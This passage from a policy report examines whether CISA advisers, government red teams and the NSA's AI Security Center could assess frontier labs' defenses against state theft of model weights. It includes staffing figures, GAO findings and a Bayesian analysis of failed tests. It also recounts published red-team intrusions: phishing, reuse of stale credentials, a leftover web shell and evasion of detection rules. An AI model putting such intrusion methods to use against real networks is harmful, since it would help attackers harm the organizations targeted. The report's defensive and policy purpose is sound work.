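Neither calls for machine-learning experience, and the agency has little AI expertise in its senior ranks. According to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, published in May 2026, CISA never replaced its chief AI officer after she left in 2025. It also did not receive initial access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, although other agencies did. An adviser might not find a colleague who knows, for example, how a training cluster saves its checkpoints.

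Advisers have limited access and time by design. The company chooses whether to invite an adviser and what to show, and the adviser cannot determine in a one-day interview whether a forgotten copy of the weights exists. A lab could offer more access and time, but CISA would need enough advisers to use them. By the latest count, it has about 97 cybersecurity advisers for the whole country. If all of them could read a lab's code and did nothing else, they would need about five years to read a billion lines at 1,000 lines an hour each.

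The confidentiality that encourages companies to talk to CISA also limits its freedom to report a failure. Under a 2002 law, companies can obtain protection for security information they give the government voluntarily. Officials may not release protected information to the public or use it for regulation. These limits make sense for an advisory service, because a water company that feared a fine would hide its worst problems. But a lab that did badly could ignore the adviser's report without its customers or the public learning of the failure. A lab that received a favorable report could advertise the visit as if it were assurance.

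### Cuts, a shutdown and a slow recovery

In June 2025, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the corps had shrunk from around 164 advisers to 97. The count of 97 is approximate because it comes from one anonymous employee, and it is now 18 months old. If it was right, the corps lost about 41 percent of its members, while CISA as a whole lost about a third of its staff through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs. The agency also lost many private contractors when the government abruptly canceled their contracts.

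CISA's workforce has hardly recovered since it shrank from about 3,300 employees in January 2025. In June 2026, MeriTalk gave the latest reported total as 2,389, but acting director Nick Andersen had told Congress in March that more people had left during that year's DHS shutdown, without saying how many. In August, Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026) put the number at about 2,200.

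In testimony reported by The Record, Andersen listed "reduced coordination with industry partners and constrained incident response capacity" among the openings the shutdown gave adversaries. For a lab under continuous attack, relying on an assessor who becomes unavailable during a budget dispute would be a serious weakness.

Since then the administration has planned to shrink and rebuild the agency at the same time. The proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would cut CISA's funding by about $700 million. Axios reported that the agency would lose up to 766 full-time employees, while MeriTalk reported a loss of nearly 900 positions. According to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*, the proposal would save money partly by consolidating "redundant security advisors and programs".

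CISA is now recruiting to rebuild its workforce. In June, MeriTalk reported a drive to recruit 329 people. Later that month, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers that he wanted about 600, and that rebuilding would take at least 12 months after the Senate confirmed a director. Smalley (2026) reported in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* that by September CISA had chosen about 250 recruits, who were waiting for security clearances. Andersen named regional field workers and the main operational divisions as priorities.

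If all 250 start work and nobody else leaves, CISA will have about 2,450 employees, roughly three-quarters of its former size. Mullin's 600 would bring it to about 85 percent. New hires also can't immediately replace experienced staff, who knew which plant manager to call and could tell when an answer was doubtful.

Hiring more advisers may not give CISA more specialists. *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency wants infrastructure experts with broad knowledge. Andersen told reporters that his staff must be able to switch subjects at short notice. That is a defensible choice for an agency with 16 sectors to cover and too few staff, because a specialist in dams is little use during an attack on hospitals. It also means that CISA is unlikely to create a group of field advisers who know AI data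 centers.

CISA's staffing problem includes its top job, which no Senate-confirmed director has held since Trump returned to office in January 2025. In November 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of the data and AI company Palantir. LoSapio joined the company in 2017 and led its infrastructure and network security group, according to Matishak and Smalley (2026), in *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain*. Someone with that background would probably understand a frontier lab better than most officials do, but a director does not carry out assessments.

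Johnson (2026), in *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*, reported that LoSapio did not commit to hiring more staff at his hearing on November 19. He promised senators an analysis of the agency's gaps and said he would ask for more money if it showed a need. His confirmation is in doubt. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*, reported that a Democratic and a Republican senator planned to place holds on the nomination, which individual senators can use to delay a vote. If the Senate adjourns without confirming him, Trump will have to nominate him again in January, when Democrats take control. A delay could also postpone the hiring of 600 people, which Mullin tied to having a confirmed director.

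Matishak (2026) reports in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* that LoSapio described the agency's role as "effectively the cybersecurity version of the 911 system". The comparison suits ransomware, where the victim knows that something is wrong and help can still limit the damage. But if a foreign service quietly copied a lab's weights, the lab might never find out, and so never ask CISA for help.

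It is uncertain how much the cuts have damaged CISA's services. In an August letter, Rep. Walkinshaw and four other House Democrats asked GAO to examine the question, writing that "little is known" about the effects (Rep. Walkinshaw's office, 2026). Axios notes that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts. Restoring the old headcount would therefore not necessarily produce an effective service, and the old service did not assess defenses against the theft of model weights.

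### Industrial control systems as a precedent

CISA has faced unfamiliar technology before. Operational technology consists of the systems that control physical equipment, such as pipeline valves or power station turbines. Securing it differs from securing office networks because operators often cannot shut a plant down to install an update, and a mistake can injure people. Federal law gives CISA a clear mandate to lead in helping owners with this risk, and the agency had an established industry to learn from. GAO's 2024 report examined how well CISA had done.

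By then CISA offered 13 products and services. They included software that guides owners through a review of their own security, a practice laboratory, and specialist reviews of an organization's system design. CISA also had a threat hunting and incident response service to help owners who suspect an intruder. Four federal employees and five contractors staffed that service for operational technology. CISA officials told GAO that nine people could not handle significant attacks in several places at once.

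GAO asked 13 outside bodies about their experience with CISA. Twelve described good experiences and seven described bad ones, so at least six had both. One complained that more than a year often passed between the report of a flaw through CISA's process and its public disclosure. The group was small, and GAO did not select it at random. It included industry councils, equipment vendors that had joined a CISA working group, and researchers who had contributed to CISA's advisories. Most of them already worked with the agency, so favorable answers may be more common among them than among plant owners in general, but they were also well placed to notice its faults.

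The results show that a generalist agency can learn to give useful help with specialized technology. But GAO asked whether the agency's services were useful, not whether its verdicts were accurate, so the results do not show that it can judge whether a particular plant would withstand a state attack.

GAO made four recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them. In spring 2026, two years later, GAO still listed all four as open:

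- CISA had developed measures of customer satisfaction, but DHS had not shown that the agency was using them to improve its services for operational technology.
- CISA had hired several specialists and planned to work out how many more it needed by September 2025. GAO had not accepted this as complete.
- CISA had issued guidance for the agencies responsible for individual sectors, but it left out the collaboration practices that GAO had asked for. Full implementation was due by March 2027.
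- CISA had adopted a policy on written agreements with those agencies in July 2025, but DHS had not provided evidence that anyone was following it.

The workforce recommendation is the most relevant to AI. In response, CISA began looking in March 2024 for regional cybersecurity advisers with experience in operational technology and utilities, evidently because it had concluded that general advisers were not enough. By September 2026, after the cuts, Andersen was asking for generalists again.

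Machine-learning infrastructure would be harder to advise on than industrial equipment. Industrial equipment often stays in place for decades, so an adviser who learns how a controller works can use that knowledge for years. AI labs change their chips, number formats and software far more quickly. An adviser trained in 2024 to estimate a stolen model's size at two bytes per weight could already be overestimating it if the lab now stores weights in a smaller format.

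### Pipelines and chemical plants

Officials formally responsible for securing pipelines and chemical plants have previously had too few staff or outdated rules. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport checks, is also responsible for US pipeline security. In December 2018, GAO reported that TSA's pipeline security branch had fallen from 14 staff in fiscal years 2012 and 2013 to one in 2014. TSA also had no workforce plan identifying the skills the branch needed, including how much cybersecurity expertise it required.

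TSA's guidelines for pipeline companies were voluntary until May 2021, when ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline and the company shut down its main fuel line for several days. Within weeks, TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive for pipelines. The visible crisis created political pressure to act, but the theft of a lab's weights might create none because the public might not hear of it for years.

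Chemical plants had a stricter system. Under a federal program that began in 2007, inspectors could check whether high-risk facilities met security standards, and the government could penalize those that did not. Inspectors, unlike field advisers, therefore had the power to act on a bad result. But the cybersecurity standards that facilities had to meet, and that officials used to evaluate them, were part of guidance DHS issued in 2009. Defense Daily's *DHS Needs To Review Cyber Security Guidance For Chemical Facilities, GAO Says* reported GAO's finding that DHS had not updated this guidance in ten years. An inspector could follow it correctly and still pass a plant that was vulnerable to newer methods of attack.

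Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, so CISA could make only voluntary visits. CISA then lost most of the staff who made them. The number of active CISA staff working on the chemical sector fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026). CISA told GAO that it had reduced or ended some services as a result, including most on-site assessments, but still offered training and cybersecurity guidance. Industry representatives said they communicated less with the agency about vulnerabilities and had lost long-standing contacts who understood chemical security.

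The same GAO report recommends that CISA find a way for chemical companies to have their workers vetted voluntarily for terrorist ties, a service they had under the expired program. Frontier labs need applicants checked for connections to a foreign intelligence service, which is harder, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough without government help. A lab that built its personnel security around a government check would need a plan in case Congress let the check lapse.

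### The breach of the chemical security tool

A company that cooperates with an assessor provides a detailed account of its own weaknesses. CISA kept such accounts in its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system where facilities reported the chemicals they held and filed vulnerability assessments and security plans. The system also held personal details of people whom facilities had submitted for terrorism checks.

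An intruder got into the system through an Ivanti remote-access device between January 23 and 26, 2024. The intruder installed a web shell, a small program for running commands on a machine from outside, and used it several times over two days. Attackers were already exploiting flaws in Ivanti's devices, and on January 19 CISA had ordered other civilian agencies to protect theirs.

CISA notified the affected companies and individuals that June. It said its investigation had found no evidence that the intruder had taken data, and that CISA had encrypted the information in the tool. But it warned that the intruder might have accessed the surveys, vulnerability assessments, security plans, personnel submissions and user accounts. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of facility data, but the investigation could have missed one, since a capable intruder can remove the traces.

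For a frontier lab, the equivalent file would be even more useful to a thief. A thorough assessment would list the location of every copy of the weights, the people who can approve access to them, the egress limit and the weaknesses the lab has not yet fixed. A foreign intelligence service with that file could skip months of reconnaissance. It might also find the assessor easier to attack than the lab, because the assessor needs a network that many clients can reach.

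Good technical protection would reduce this risk, and CISA's encryption may have prevented a worse outcome in 2024. Assessors could also leave the detailed findings on the lab's own protected systems and take away only a short conclusion. A second official would then find it harder to check the work, but a central database of unfixed weaknesses at several labs would be an obvious target for an OC5 operation. Staff habits also affect the risk. ITPro has reported that an interim chief of CISA uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT.

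### The best case for the advisers

In the advisers' defense, states use simple methods when those work. In November 2023 an attacker got into equipment that regulated water pressure for two townships in Pennsylvania, an incident that GAO's 2024 report mentions. US agencies attributed the campaign that included this attack to hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and said the attackers had probably exploited poor password security and equipment exposed to the internet, both of which CISA's baseline goals cover.

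More capable services also exploit publicly known flaws. In August 2025, agencies from the United States and allied countries described how Chinese state hackers had broken into telecommunications networks around the world. The hackers had considerable success with known flaws, and the agencies had not observed them using zero-days. An ordinary vulnerability scan can find many known flaws.

LoSapio took a similar view at his hearing. Asked how to make the country more resilient, he talked about inventories, evaluation and patching, and the need to "understand the landscape of the systems you have out in the wild". A lab that followed this advice might find a copy of its weights that an engineering team had left with a second cloud provider.

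This argument justifies sending advisers to labs and their suppliers, but not relying on their judgment of whether a lab could withstand a state. A state that can get in through a known flaw has no reason to reveal a secret one, so it may have secret flaws that don't appear in any record of its attacks. Basic security removes the easiest routes and makes an OC5 attacker spend more time and risk more exposure, but the attacker can still turn to zero-days, bribery or a chip supplier. An adviser can help a lab with basic security without being able to say how the lab would fare against those methods.

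Supporters can also argue that field advisers do not need to be experts in everything. Cybersecurity Dive describes their job as helping to connect companies with federal resources. They can refer a company to CISA's red team or its specialist reviewers, much as a general practitioner refers patients to specialists.

Referral works only if the generalist recognizes the problem and a specialist is available. An adviser may record a lab's egress limit as a strength without realizing that it was calculated from the wrong model size. For industrial equipment, the specialists available included a response service of nine people. For model weights, knowledge of state methods is mostly held by the intelligence agencies, and CISA's formal links with them have been weak. GAO found in 2024 that CISA had not fully followed any of five good practices for collaborating with the National Security Agency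 on operational technology. GAO gave CISA no credit on two of them, accountability and written agreements.

Those links are easier to repair than the gap in machine-learning knowledge, and CISA could do this with a few advisers assigned to the regions where labs and large data centers are concentrated. These advisers could learn the warning signs and whom to call. They could also visit the smaller companies that serve a lab, such as data-labeling contractors, maintenance firms and power suppliers, which are less likely to have strong security teams. A state attacker may well start with one of those companies, and an adviser who asked them about passwords, updates and visitor badges would find weaknesses worth fixing.

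## Government teams that test defenses by attacking them

CISA's field advisers can refer a company to the agency's red team, which tests defenses by trying to break in. A break-in can find things that staff have forgotten and so wouldn't mention in an interview, such as an old password file. It also tests whether the people who watch the network would notice an intruder, which a questionnaire can't establish.

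Microsoft and Google have their own red teams, and newer AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside testers in some cases, according to Mitch and colleagues. They argue that government teams could still add to this testing. Some government teams draw on classified intelligence about how countries such as China and Russia operate, so they can imitate methods that a commercial tester may never have seen. Their tests can also run longer. CISA once spent eight months on a single federal agency, whereas commercial tests typically last two to three months, judging by several providers' websites. Government testers have also worked on isolated networks that hold classified information, which resemble the closed network in the SL5 draft more than ordinary office networks do.

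CISA has published detailed accounts of some of its tests. Two released in 2024, before the agency's cuts, show the value of time and persistence more than that of secret knowledge, because the testers got in using publicly known methods.

### Five months unnoticed in a federal agency

In early 2023, CISA's red team began testing a large, unnamed civilian agency. The law allows CISA to look for weaknesses in federal systems without warning, and only a few trusted contacts at the agency knew about the test. The team imitated a sophisticated state attacker for about five months, then worked openly with the agency's staff for three more.

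The testers first got in through a web server on which the agency had not installed an available update. They promptly told their contacts at the agency, which took more than two weeks to fix the flaw. By then the testers had a foothold, and they went on to take over the server's part of the network. They could not get from there into the main office network because they had no passwords for it. They then sent fraudulent emails to employees and got in through one of those emails.

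The team found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had extensive privileges, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team used them to take control of the whole office network, reach its most sensitive servers and cross into a partner organization's network. CISA notes that ordinary assessments rarely test connections between organizations, partly because of network ownership and legal agreements. A lab has similar connections to its cloud providers and contractors.

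After five months, the agency's security center did not appear to be investigating, despite plenty of signs. Security software had caught several of the testers' tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into odd behavior on some servers without the security center knowing. The testers could see what the administrators were doing and moved their tools.

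The defenders were also used to catching their own internal red team, whose methods they knew. CISA's team used different methods and evaded nearly all of their detection rules. A lab that hires the same testers every year could likewise become good at detecting only those testers.

During the test, a bug in one of the testers' tools accidentally produced 8 GB of continuous network traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual. A thief who could send out 8 GB of stolen data every day would need 125 days to take one terabyte of model weights, which is less than the five months the testers went unnoticed. A frontier lab probably watches its outgoing traffic more closely than this agency did, but it would need a test like this one to be sure.

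During the joint phase, the testers met the agency's technical staff every week. They withheld the names of the files and machines they had used, so the defenders had to learn to find them. Response times improved, and the defenders uncovered activity they had missed. CISA recommended several layers of protection, stricter separation between parts of the network, and a record of normal behavior to help staff spot anything unusual. The agency removed more than 30 percent of the accounts its Windows software logged in with, rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch, and began watching for servers that unexpectedly sent data out.

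A good survey might have led to many of the same recommendations, but it would not have shown the agency that an intruder could stay for five months.

### An operator whose defenders fought back

The second test took about three months. A critical infrastructure operator had asked for it, as a private company must before CISA can test its systems. According to CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), the team started without inside knowledge and failed at first. The team sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One of them opened two malicious files, but a protection the team had not known about blocked the files.

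The team then found a web shell on one of the operator's public servers. A third party had apparently left it there after an earlier security assessment, creating a way past the operator's defenses. The operator's security staff had also reported a flaw in the server, but leadership had given the repair low priority.

Within a week the testers had spread to several other servers and obtained keys to two accounts that controlled hundreds more. During the test they also reached several sensitive business systems, a domain controller (the server that manages accounts across a network), and a dashboard for industrial equipment (CISA, 2024).

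This time the defenders fought back, but only after CISA formally notified the operator of the flaw and the web shell. The operator's staff then began to search for intruders and noticed, for example, that someone was using a powerful key at unusual times and for unusually long sessions. Over several weeks they cut off much of the testing team's access, until it held only four machines. The team still reached some of the sensitive systems. Eventually the two sides agreed that the defenders would keep watching and reporting but stop blocking, so that the test could continue.

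A real attacker would not have told the operator about the hole, so the defenders' success partly reflects help they would not normally get. Anything the team reached after the defenders agreed to stand down proves that a route existed, but not that the team could have used it against people trying to stop it. An official relying on a similar test of a lab would need to know which results came before such an agreement and which came after.

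CISA concluded that the operator relied too heavily on security software on individual machines and had too little protection on the network. It also recommended continuous training for staff and criticized the operator's leadership for underestimating a risk that the operator's own experts had identified.

Neither target was an AI company, and both had weaknesses that a well-run lab should have fixed. The tests therefore don't show how CISA's team would do against a lab without forgotten passwords or unpatched servers. The team might well fail to get in, and an official would then have to decide how much to infer from that failure about the lab's defenses.

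### What a failed break-in proves

Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a lab's defense is too weak to stop a top-tier state attacker. A red team then tries to steal a file that stands in for the weights, and fails. How much this should reassure the official depends on how good the team is.

Suppose first that the team would beat a weak defense 80 percent of the time and a strong one 5 percent. If it attacked 200 labs, half of them with weak defenses, it would fail against 20 of the weak defenses and 95 of the strong ones. Only 20 of the 115 failures would involve a weak defense, so after a failed attack the official should lower the probability that the defense is weak from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

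A less capable team might beat a weak defense only 20 percent of the time. It would fail against 80 of the weak labs and 95 of the strong ones. About 46 percent of the labs that withstood the attack (80 of 175) would be weak, so the official would have learned almost nothing from the team's failure.

In general, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the defense is weak after a failed attack as p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)(1 − s)], where p is the starting doubt, w is the team's success rate against weak defenses and s is its success rate against strong ones. The table shows the results for both teams and adds a higher starting doubt of 90 percent, which may be more realistic today because Anthropic itself says that no frontier developer can yet stop the most capable state attackers.

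| Starting doubt | Team's success rate against a weak defense | Doubt after a failed attack | Doubt after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 50% | 20% | 46% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 65% | 99% |
| 90% | 20% | 88% | 97% |

A successful attack is strong evidence that a defense is too weak, no matter which team carries it out. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that it is strong enough. If the official starts out 90 percent sure that the defense is too weak, they will still think it probably is, even after the better team fails.

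Repeating the test helps only if each attempt is independent of the others. About nine independent failures by the weaker team would provide as much reassurance as one failure by the stronger team. But if the same people return with the same tools, they will probably fail for the same reasons, so the later attempts add little.

Testers are usually forbidden to use blackmail or tamper with suppliers, which weakens the evidence further. Suppose half of the weak labs are weak only in ways the testers are not allowed to exploit, and the better team does no better against those labs than against strong ones. It would then fail against about 58 of the 100 weak labs, and a failure would lower the official's doubt only from 50 percent to 38 percent.

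These success rates are invented for illustration. CISA's published tests cannot provide real rates, because the agency chose which tests to publish and had no particular reason to choose typical ones. A government could estimate its teams' success rates by having them attack test networks with hidden weaknesses, ideally ones that foreign services have exploited elsewhere. Until it does, an official has to judge a team by indirect signs, such as its experience, staffing and knowledge of the systems it attacks.

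### The Pentagon's red teams

The US military has its own red teams, which attack its networks during exercises and tests. The NSA certifies these teams, and Cyber Command accredits them. *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams* (Edwards, 2024) reports on the policy that governs their work. Certification is a sign that a team is properly trained and follows authorized procedures, but it does not give the success rate that the calculation needs.

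Some of these teams' work resembles a state operation more closely than CISA's tests of the agency and the operator did. The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), gives them resources to imitate advanced attackers. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts more than 70 assessments in the year to September 2025. They included six long-running campaigns against military networks and nine tests of physical security, in which teams looked for ways into facilities that would also give an attacker access to the computers inside. A state could combine physical and network access in the same way to steal a lab's weights.

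The teams have some experience with AI. Mitch and colleagues write that the teams have worked with national laboratories and universities since at least 2022 to develop assessments of AI systems. In October 2024, DOT&E's program took part in an event that paired AI-enabled tools for attack and defense, and over the following year it hosted three working groups on assessment methods. But AI was only one of 17 special assessments and projects that year, and the work was about the security of AI that the military uses. Testing whether an enemy could mislead or disable such a system is different from testing whether a spy could copy a frontier model's weights. Mitch and colleagues treat the work as a possible starting point for tests of weight security.

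The teams are also short of people. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, DOT&E writes that demand for their work is increasing and that the Pentagon needs more trained testers. It adds that test teams need more expertise in several technologies, including cloud systems and the use of AI in attack and defense. Both matter at a frontier lab. The office also says, in general terms, that the Pentagon must invest in keeping talented people in fields such as cyber operations and AI.

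These shortages are long-standing. After the SolarWinds attack, which gave hackers access to many commercial networks, DOT&E reported that the red teams were "stretched thin by high demand". For fiscal 2022, it blamed "persistent resource and personnel shortfalls" for the Pentagon's limited ability to test itself against simulated state attacks.

The teams are also finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there, according to the latest report. Defenses may have improved, but the teams may also have failed to keep up, and DOT&E says they need more resources. The calculation above is ambiguous in the same way, because a failed attack can result from either a strong defense or a weak team.

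DOT&E itself has lost capacity since the defense secretary ordered a reorganization in May 2025. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. To lend a red team to a lab, the Pentagon would have to take that team off military work, and it would have fewer people to judge whether the test was any good.

### CISA's red team after the cuts

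In March 2025, a contractor and CISA gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to the agency's red team. Christopher Chenoweth, a senior tester whose employer had a contract with CISA, wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had cut "our entire red team and all support roles". He said more than 100 people lost their positions and that DOGE cut a second red team the following week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*.

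CISA replied on March 12 that it had not "laid off" its red team. It said that it had ended contracts to eliminate duplication and that its red team remained "among the best in the world".

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an agency that cancels a contract lays off none of its own employees but still loses the contractor's testers. Chenoweth's figure includes support staff, so it does not show how many testers left. Mitch and colleagues concluded that the red team had shrunk. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) contradicts the agency more directly, reporting that the cuts also included red-team members who were probationary federal employees.

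There appears to be no public count of CISA's current testers, but the indirect evidence is discouraging. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) lists reduced threat-hunting capacity among the main changes at the agency in 2025. The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations* reports acting director Andersen's testimony during the 2026 shutdown that CISA had 1,000 vacancies and that six members of a highly technical team had resigned on a single day. That team, which hunts for intruders and responds to incidents, is separate from the red team, but its members have similar skills and could find work at the same private employers.

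A lab that invited CISA might not get the team that carried out the 2023 test. It would have to ask beforehand how many testers were available, for how long, and whether any had worked on machine-learning infrastructure.

### Why labs might refuse

Mitch and colleagues propose that the government offer its red teams to frontier labs. Defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure can already use such services for free. With a lab's consent, an agency could also share anonymized findings with other labs, much as the NSA and CISA drew on many of their own assessments in 2023 to publish a list of ten common configuration mistakes. Anonymity would be harder to preserve with so few frontier labs.

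The proposal depends on the labs agreeing, and Mitch and colleagues expect some to hesitate. A lab may want to protect its intellectual property, and it is obliged to keep its customers' data private. It may also fear that the test will disrupt its work or reveal weaknesses that lead to more government scrutiny. Since labs already have in-house or commercial testers, they may not see why they need government ones.

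CISA's test of the infrastructure operator supports the worry about disruption. CISA wrote that a real attack would have forced the operator to shut down an important server that the testers had taken over, seriously affecting its business. The forgotten web shell shows that testers can also leave a network less secure than they found it. Even military commands, which are used to such tests, were still cautious in 2025 about simulated attacks that might interfere with their exercises. A lab could reduce the danger by agreeing with the testers in advance which systems are off limits, and by requiring them to list and remove everything they install.

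Having the testers try to steal a dummy file instead of the real weights would partly address the concern about intellectual property. But they might still come across research plans, source code or customers' conversations on the way to the file. Strict rules about what they may copy or keep would help, although the lab would still be trusting a government team with detailed knowledge of its defenses.

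The fear of scrutiny is harder to deal with. As with CISA's advisers, confidentiality encourages a lab to cooperate but leaves outsiders without a result they can rely on. As a compromise, the regulator could learn only whether the dummy file got out and whether the lab closed the route by an agreed date.

Congress could also require labs to accept testing. Under the strictest arrangement that Mitch and colleagues describe, developers of high-risk models would have to meet security standards, and independent government testers would attack their systems as one of the checks. Labs could then no longer refuse testing, but the shortage of testers would get worse.

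As a first step, Mitch and colleagues suggest a "purple team", an exercise in which the attackers (red) and the defenders (blue) work together openly. At a lab, the testers might announce that they will copy a dummy file out of the protected network at a certain speed. If the lab's monitoring raises an alarm, the testers try again more slowly. If it doesn't, the defenders find out why, fix the problem and repeat the test. The lab can stop the exercise at any time and decides how much the testers see.

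The military already holds cooperative events of this kind. DOT&E counted 12 in fiscal 2025, including purple-team exercises, and reported that system owners could fix some of the problems almost immediately. The joint exercises foreseen in a June 2026 government memorandum could take a similar form. At a lab, the government testers would also learn from the engineers, who could show them where training software saves its checkpoints and how researchers move models between machines. The testers would need to know this before they could attack such a system competently.

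The most important finding of the 2023 test concerned whether defenders would notice an unexpected intruder, which an open exercise cannot show. CISA started that test in secret and then moved to open cooperation. A lab could reverse the order, running open exercises until it trusts the testers and then allowing a covert attack that only a few of its executives know about.

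## The NSA's AI Security Center

Intelligence agencies know things about state methods that CISA's advisers and most commercial testers don't, and the NSA probably knows the most. It intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks, and it protects US military and classified systems against countries that do the same. Since 2023 it has had an AI Security Center, which Congress has told to write guidance on preventing theft by foreign states.

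### From a 2023 announcement to a new name

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. He said it would help industry "understand the threats against their intellectual property" (The Washington Times, 2023), so theft was among its concerns from the start. The NSA placed it inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. A year later, The Washington Times (2024) reported that more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies had joined the Collaboration Center's work and that the Collaboration Center was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. The newspaper said these partnerships were meant to expose how foreign adversaries use AI, which is a different task from checking a lab's defenses.

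Congress gave the center a legal basis in December 2024, in the annual defense act. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504 ("Establishment of Artificial Intelligence Security Center")*, available in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, assigns the center two functions. The first is to provide guidance on defending against techniques for extracting information about an AI system, or learning to manipulate it, in order to undermine its security. The second is to promote the secure adoption of AI by defense contractors and by the managers of national security systems, the government's military and classified networks. The NSA's director can add other functions.

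The director can also close the center from December 2027, but must first give Congress's intelligence committees at least six months' notice in a report explaining why. A lab working to the SL5 Task Force's schedule of 2028 or 2029 can't assume the center will still exist when the lab needs an assessor.

The center has since changed its name but remains in the same office. Its web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, uses "super intelligence" where the agency used to write "artificial intelligence". A presidential memorandum in June 2026 still used the old name, while an NSA press release of October 20 used the new one. According to the page, the center's mission is to promote the secure development and adoption of AI within national security systems and the defense industry, which leaves out frontier labs unless they count as defense contractors. But on the same page, the center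 also promises to collaborate with industry and includes model theft in its definition of the field.

### Why the NSA comes closest to knowing state methods

The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it learns which defenses are effective and which only look impressive. It also learns how other intelligence services operate by investigating their attacks on American systems. Its offensive and defensive work can overlap. Citing *The New York Times*, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that the NSA experimentally used Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defenses of US military networks. The agency was also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

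The agency's public warnings reveal a little of this knowledge. Between late August and early October 2026, the NSA joined other agencies in two advisories on Chinese hacking groups, one about the theft of sensitive data. It also released two technical reports on tampering with application-specific chips during design and manufacture. Some AI accelerators are chips of this kind, so the reports are relevant to a part of the SL5 draft that few private assessors could judge.

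However, the NSA knows less about recruited insiders. Recruiting a spy inside a lab would be a job for an agency like the CIA, and catching one is mainly the FBI's job. The NSA could say more about a wiretap or an altered chip than about whether a lab's vetting would expose an engineer paid by a foreign intelligence service.

The center may also be unable to use everything the agency knows. It belongs to the part of the NSA that deals with companies, and nothing public indicates how often the agency's own hackers work for it. Those hackers would have a reason to hold back their best methods, because if they attacked a lab with a zero-day they also use abroad, the lab's monitoring might record it, and the flaw would lose its value once the vendor fixed it. As with any restricted red team, a failed attack without those methods is weaker evidence that a lab's defenses work.

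### What Congress and the White House have asked for

The center's most relevant duty comes from Section 6601 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. It requires guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), the NSA's director has to identify:

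- vulnerabilities in advanced AI, especially the problems peculiar to protecting it from theft or sabotage by states
- parts of the supply chain or development process that would help a foreign state advance its own AI, or let it compromise American systems, if it gained access to them
- strategies for identifying, protecting against, detecting, responding to and recovering from such attacks

This nearly describes the missing standard for protecting weights. But Congress set no deadline, and the director can publish the guidance "at unclassified or classified levels" and choose who receives it. The NSA may work with companies on it and may supply computing power, but only if the companies volunteer. The section gives nobody the power to inspect a lab.

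A 2025 House bill, H.R. 3919, would have had the same center write an "AI Security Playbook". According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, the bill defined the technology it covered by a model's capabilities, such as matching experts at offensive hacking. Section 6601 refers only to advanced AI. Section 1513 of the 2026 act has more force. According to Lawfare, it mandates security standards for AI that the Pentagon buys, and these will become requirements in the relevant contracts. A lab that sells to the Pentagon may therefore have to meet a binding standard meant to protect the Pentagon, while the guidance meant to protect the lab's weights from theft remains optional.

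The second mandate is section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It gave the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced American AI. The NSA's director is to act through the center. The memorandum lists six forms the help "may" take, so a partnership could include only one of them or all six.

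| Form of help in the memorandum | What it could add at a frontier lab |
|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | Warnings about which services are targeting the lab, and how |
| Joint AI red-team exercises | Practice against state methods, if the target is the lab's network and not only the model's behavior |
| Help with vetting staff | Checks against government records that a private company cannot see |
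| Joint security research that companies cannot undertake alone | Progress on open problems, such as controlling what programs do on an AI chip |
| Better physical and cyber security for data centers | Experience with shielding and with inspecting hardware |
| Technical support like that for defense contractors | Free services, which for contractors have included scans of internet-facing machines |

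Help with vetting may be the most valuable of the six forms of help, because labs cannot get it anywhere else. The last, scanning a contractor's public machines, may be less impressive than it sounds. It is useful against commodity threats, and CISA already offers something similar.

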